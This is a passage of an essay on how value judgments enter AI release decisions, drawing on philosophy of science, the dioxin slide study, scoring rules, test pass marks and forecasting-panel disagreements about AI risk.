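Deciding how much work to put into a forecast involves a value judgment. The usual scoring rules all reward honesty, but they reward effort on different questions. Under the Brier score, a forecast that is 1.2 percentage points too low receives the same expected penalty whether the true chance is 2% or 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is about 22 times as large at 2% as at 50%. A sponsor who cares most about rare disasters should therefore prefer the logarithmic score, and this preference is a value judgment.

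Scoring also can't stop forecasters from acting on their own values. The Brier score barely penalizes small misstatements about rare events, so a forecaster who thought the board was reckless could overstate the risk to prevent a release, and one who wanted the release could just as easily understate it.

Finally, scoring a forecast does not evaluate the question or the evidence behind it. Someone still has to decide what counts as an incident and run the tests that forecasters rely on.

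### One set of slides, three results

In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that inductive risk arises long before anyone states a conclusion, because scientists can make mistakes when they choose a method, classify their data or interpret the results. Her main example is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals.

Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of liver tumours in rats given dioxin in 1978. A pathologist re-examined the slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three examinations produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists disagreed on some cases and settled them by majority vote. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

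A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth a cancer protects public health but may impose needless costs on industry, while one who calls them all harmless spares industry those costs but may put the public at risk. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help prevent bias, but at the higher doses the pathologists could see other liver damage and knew from it that the rats had been dosed.

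How scientists interpreted the results mattered even more. With only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't detect a 1% increase in cancer. Some scientists thought low doses were harmless, while others thought the study was too small to tell. Countries that assumed there was a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't.

AI companies make a similar assumption when they treat a model below a capability threshold as adding no serious risk. The laboratory trial with 153 novices was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from language models. Whether a company should treat "no significant effect" as "no effect" depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a real effect.

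Douglas does not think values can replace evidence. Wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is. She also accepts that values hardly matter when scientists are almost certain, or when a mistake would affect nobody outside their field. But she argues that some choices affect the public and never reach the officials who are supposed to weigh the consequences.

### Hedging until little doubt remains

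*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) replies that scientists don't have to make these choices for other people. They can report the tumour count under each reading of the slides, run the analysis with and without assuming a safe dose, and show how the answer changes. Betz thinks this matters for democracy, because otherwise a few experts would help set society's goals.

Douglas had objected that a statement about uncertainty can itself be wrong, so scientists still have to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz answers that they can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the fact that coal burns. His model is the UN climate panel's guidance for its report authors, which distinguishes six levels of knowledge. Scientists who know little say so, and as they learn more, they can report whether a quantity will rise or fall, then its order of magnitude, a range, a likelihood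 and finally a full probability distribution.

AI forecasters could follow this guidance. After thousands of trials, they could give a distribution for how often people get past a filter, but for biological attacks they might be able to give only an order of magnitude.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also argues that a single probability is often the wrong format. In its example, one side of a die definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET thinks AI risk is more like this die than a normal one, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance.

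The most hedged claims are often the least useful. "An incident is possible" is true of almost any model. Suppose the experts are confident only that the risk of releasing now is between 0.1% and 5%. In the release example, the break-even risk is about 2.2% if an incident costs $60 billion. That falls within the experts' range, so the board still doesn't know whether to release now. If it asks for a narrower range, the experts have to decide how much evidence justifies leaving out 5%, which is the kind of value judgment Rudner described.

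Giving the board the wide range still has some merit, because the board would then have to decide how cautious to be, and that decision belongs to the board.

Experts can also make their advice conditional on values. In *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, Carrier (2021) suggests that advisers state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and prepare several policy packages for different goals. In the release example, a panel could say that releasing now is better if each death counts as a $5 million loss and that waiting is better if each counts as a $10 million loss. Both statements can be true whatever the panel's members think a life is worth.

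Officials don't always accept advice in this form. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers have to make value judgments for practical reasons, partly because of how they must report their results. For example, the EU's Code of Practice lets companies describe a risk as "unlikely". An expert who believes the chance is 5% has to decide whether that word fits, and the decision may affect what a reader does. Asking for numbers would remove this particular problem.

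### Four choices in testing a model

A release decision involves several value judgments that come before the forecast. The board can make most of them openly, but it needs help from specialists.

| Choice | Is a value judgment unavoidable? | Can the board make it openly? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a serious incident | Yes | Yes, though someone else should rule on doubtful cases |
| How hard testers try to draw out an ability | Yes | Partly, by setting a budget and a rule for when to stop |
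| When a test counts as passed | Only for whoever sets the pass mark | Yes, if testers report the number of failures |
| Which harms get a forecast | Yes | Yes, but it may not know about all of them |

OpenAI's two frameworks set very different cutoffs for serious harm. Suppose forecasters put the chance of at least 10 deaths at 5%, at least 50 at 2% and at least 1,000 at 0.3%. All three forecasts could be correct, so a board that asks only for the chance of a "serious" incident will get a figure that depends on how someone defined "serious". It could avoid this by asking for all three forecasts.

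Some cases will be doubtful even with a clear definition. For example, if criminals use the model to attack a hospital and a very sick patient dies, it may be unclear whether the attack caused the death. The board can write a rule for such cases in advance, such as counting a death if the attack probably contributed to it. Whoever applies the rule will have the same discretion as the pathologists, so they should have no stake in the release.

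Testers may find some of a model's abilities only after weeks of effort with different prompts and tools. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden ability that would add 15 percentage points to the risk of an incident. Another month of testing would have a 50% chance of finding it, and the company could then fix the problem. The extra month would lower the risk by 0.75 percentage points on average and cost users about $333 million, a third of the cost of a three-month delay.

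The extra month is worth it if an incident costs $60 billion, because it avoids $450 million of expected loss, but not if an incident costs $40 billion, because it then avoids only $300 million. Testers therefore can't tell when to stop unless they know what the board thinks an incident costs.

The board could give testers its estimate of the cost or set a minimum amount of work. It can't supervise every prompt, so testers should also report how their results changed as they worked. If the results were still improving in the last week of testing, forecasters should expect criminals with more time to get further.

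**Pass marks.** Suppose a model that fails 3% of the time is acceptable and one that fails 6% of the time is not. A company could test either with 100 prompts, but any pass mark will produce some mistakes:

| Rule for passing | Chance of failing the acceptable model | Chance of passing the unacceptable model |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 failures in 100 | 8% | 44% |
| At most 3 failures in 100 | 35% | 14% |
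| At most 15 failures in 300 | 2% | 28% |

With 100 prompts, the company can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Which rule is better depends on how serious a needless delay is compared with a bad release. A larger test can reduce both kinds of mistake, as the first and last rows show. Enlarging a test is much harder for toxicologists, because a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s.

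Jeffrey's advice works well here. Testers don't need a pass mark if they report four failures in 100 and let forecasters use that number. The board can then apply its own limit to the forecast. Someone still has to decide whether each answer counts as a failure, but testers can report both a strict count and a lenient one.

A harm that nobody forecasts counts as zero when the board adds up expected losses. If a company asks forecasters only about weapons and cyberattacks, the board will learn nothing about discrimination in hiring, even if the forecasts are perfect. Choosing which harms to forecast is a value judgment, but it also takes knowledge. Specialists may know about dangers that the board has never heard of, and job applicants may notice problems that specialists miss. The board could ask both groups for suggestions and add a question about any other harm above a certain size.

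None of this makes forecasts completely free of values. According to the philosopher Matthew Brown, most specialists reject the ideal of value-free science, although the debate is not settled. Dressel's *Inductive risk* defines a more modest version of the ideal as avoiding significant value judgments "as much as possible" when making scientific choices. A fact-value split needs only this version. Testers can make many small choices without undermining the split, as long as the board makes the ones that could change its decision.

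### Forecasts that follow a person's outlook

Forecasters can disagree enormously even when they agree on the question and have the same evidence. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for the sources of their disagreement.

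| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

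Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. They could summarize the other side's views well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together, and one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

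Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities.

These are differences in outlook rather than values. Two people can agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether history is a good guide to its probability, so the study doesn't show that people's values determined their forecasts. The institute does raise the possibility that factors other than evidence played a part, and for both groups one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds.

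Either way, a board faces a similar practical problem. The final forecasts differ by a factor of about 170, so whoever picks the panel can largely determine its answer. The institute recruited people because they disagreed, so most panels would probably be less divided. Even so, an organizer should say how they chose the members and publish the spread of forecasts as well as the median.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, including very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. How much to care about harm after 2100 is a value judgment, and it determines whether the groups seem to disagree completely or only slightly.

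The institute's 2022 tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

Track records so far give a board little help in choosing which side to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from September 2025, examined the 38 questions from that tournament whose answers were known, and found almost no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about long-term risks. Specialists did better on AI progress, but those questions asked for test scores, which are very different to forecast from a catastrophe. On four tests, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters.

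### Courts, committees and conversations

In the 1960s the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed separating facts from values through what people later called a science court. Scientists would argue each side of a technical dispute before judges from other fields, who would rule on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. The idea attracted a lot of interest in the 1970s but never became a permanent institution.

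A science court could help with a dispute over whether the risk of a release is 2% or 0.8%, because each side would have to answer the other's best evidence in public. But judges who give a verdict on the facts have to decide how much proof is enough, which is the value judgment Rudner described. They would do better to give a probability and explain it.

The most influential American attempt was the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). Critics had challenged government decisions on saccharin, asbestos and other substances, and Congress wanted more reliable and objective science. The report's committee had to consider whether moving risk assessment into a separate organization would help. It recommended no radical reorganization because the basic problem was incomplete data, which a new organization wouldn't fix.

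The 1983 committee wanted a "conceptual distinction, not separation" between assessing risks and managing them, according to Warner North, one of its members, in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). It expected the people who assess risks and the people who manage them to talk to each other, though the committee's report is often cited as support for a strict split. North thought that health agencies had arguably gone too far in keeping the two groups apart.

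The 1983 report also acknowledged that risk assessments contain policy judgments. It proposed making these judgments in advance. An agency would publish general rules for filling gaps in the data, such as a rule on whether to assume that a safe dose exists, and depart from them only for scientific reasons. Assessors would then have less freedom to choose the assumption that gave a convenient answer.

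An AI company could also set default assumptions before it tests a model, such as how much more successful criminals will be than its testers. But North reports that agencies rarely used their freedom to replace default assumptions with better science, even for major decisions. A company's defaults could go out of date much faster than an agency's, so it should review them whenever its models improve substantially.

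In 1996 another committee of the National Research Council went further and called for repeated exchange between analysts and the people affected by a decision, starting with the choice of questions. Analysts would report what they found, those affected would say what was missing, and the analysts would then do more analysis.

The best argument for strictly separating forecasts from value judgments is that it protects forecasters from pressure. If a chief executive can keep asking whether 2% is right, the panel may lower its estimate to 1.4% without anyone lying. A written forecast that the panel finishes before hearing what the board wants is much harder to influence, and outsiders can check it later. Douglas supports hiding information from researchers, where possible, for a similar reason.

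The best argument for the iterative approach is that a strict split can produce an excellent answer to the wrong question. A panel that never speaks to hospital staff may forecast thefts of patient records when the staff are more worried about cancelled operations. Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, adds that a strict split can be a façade, with disagreements about what people want argued as if they were technical. Scientists can almost always make a reasonable case for another method or more data, so a party that dislikes a finding can usually find an expert to dispute it.

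Repeated exchange is slow for companies that release models every few months. The company will usually have more staff and money to take part than the people its model could harm, and each round gives it another chance to press for a lower forecast.

The two approaches work best at different stages. The board should talk to forecasters and to people the release could affect while it is writing the questions. The panel should then make its forecast without hearing from anyone who wants a particular answer, and publish it before the board decides. If the board thinks the panel has missed something, it can ask a new question in writing, but the first forecast should stay on the record. A director who believes the risk is 1.4% would then have to give the panel new evidence, and one who simply cares less about incidents would have to argue for a different value of H.
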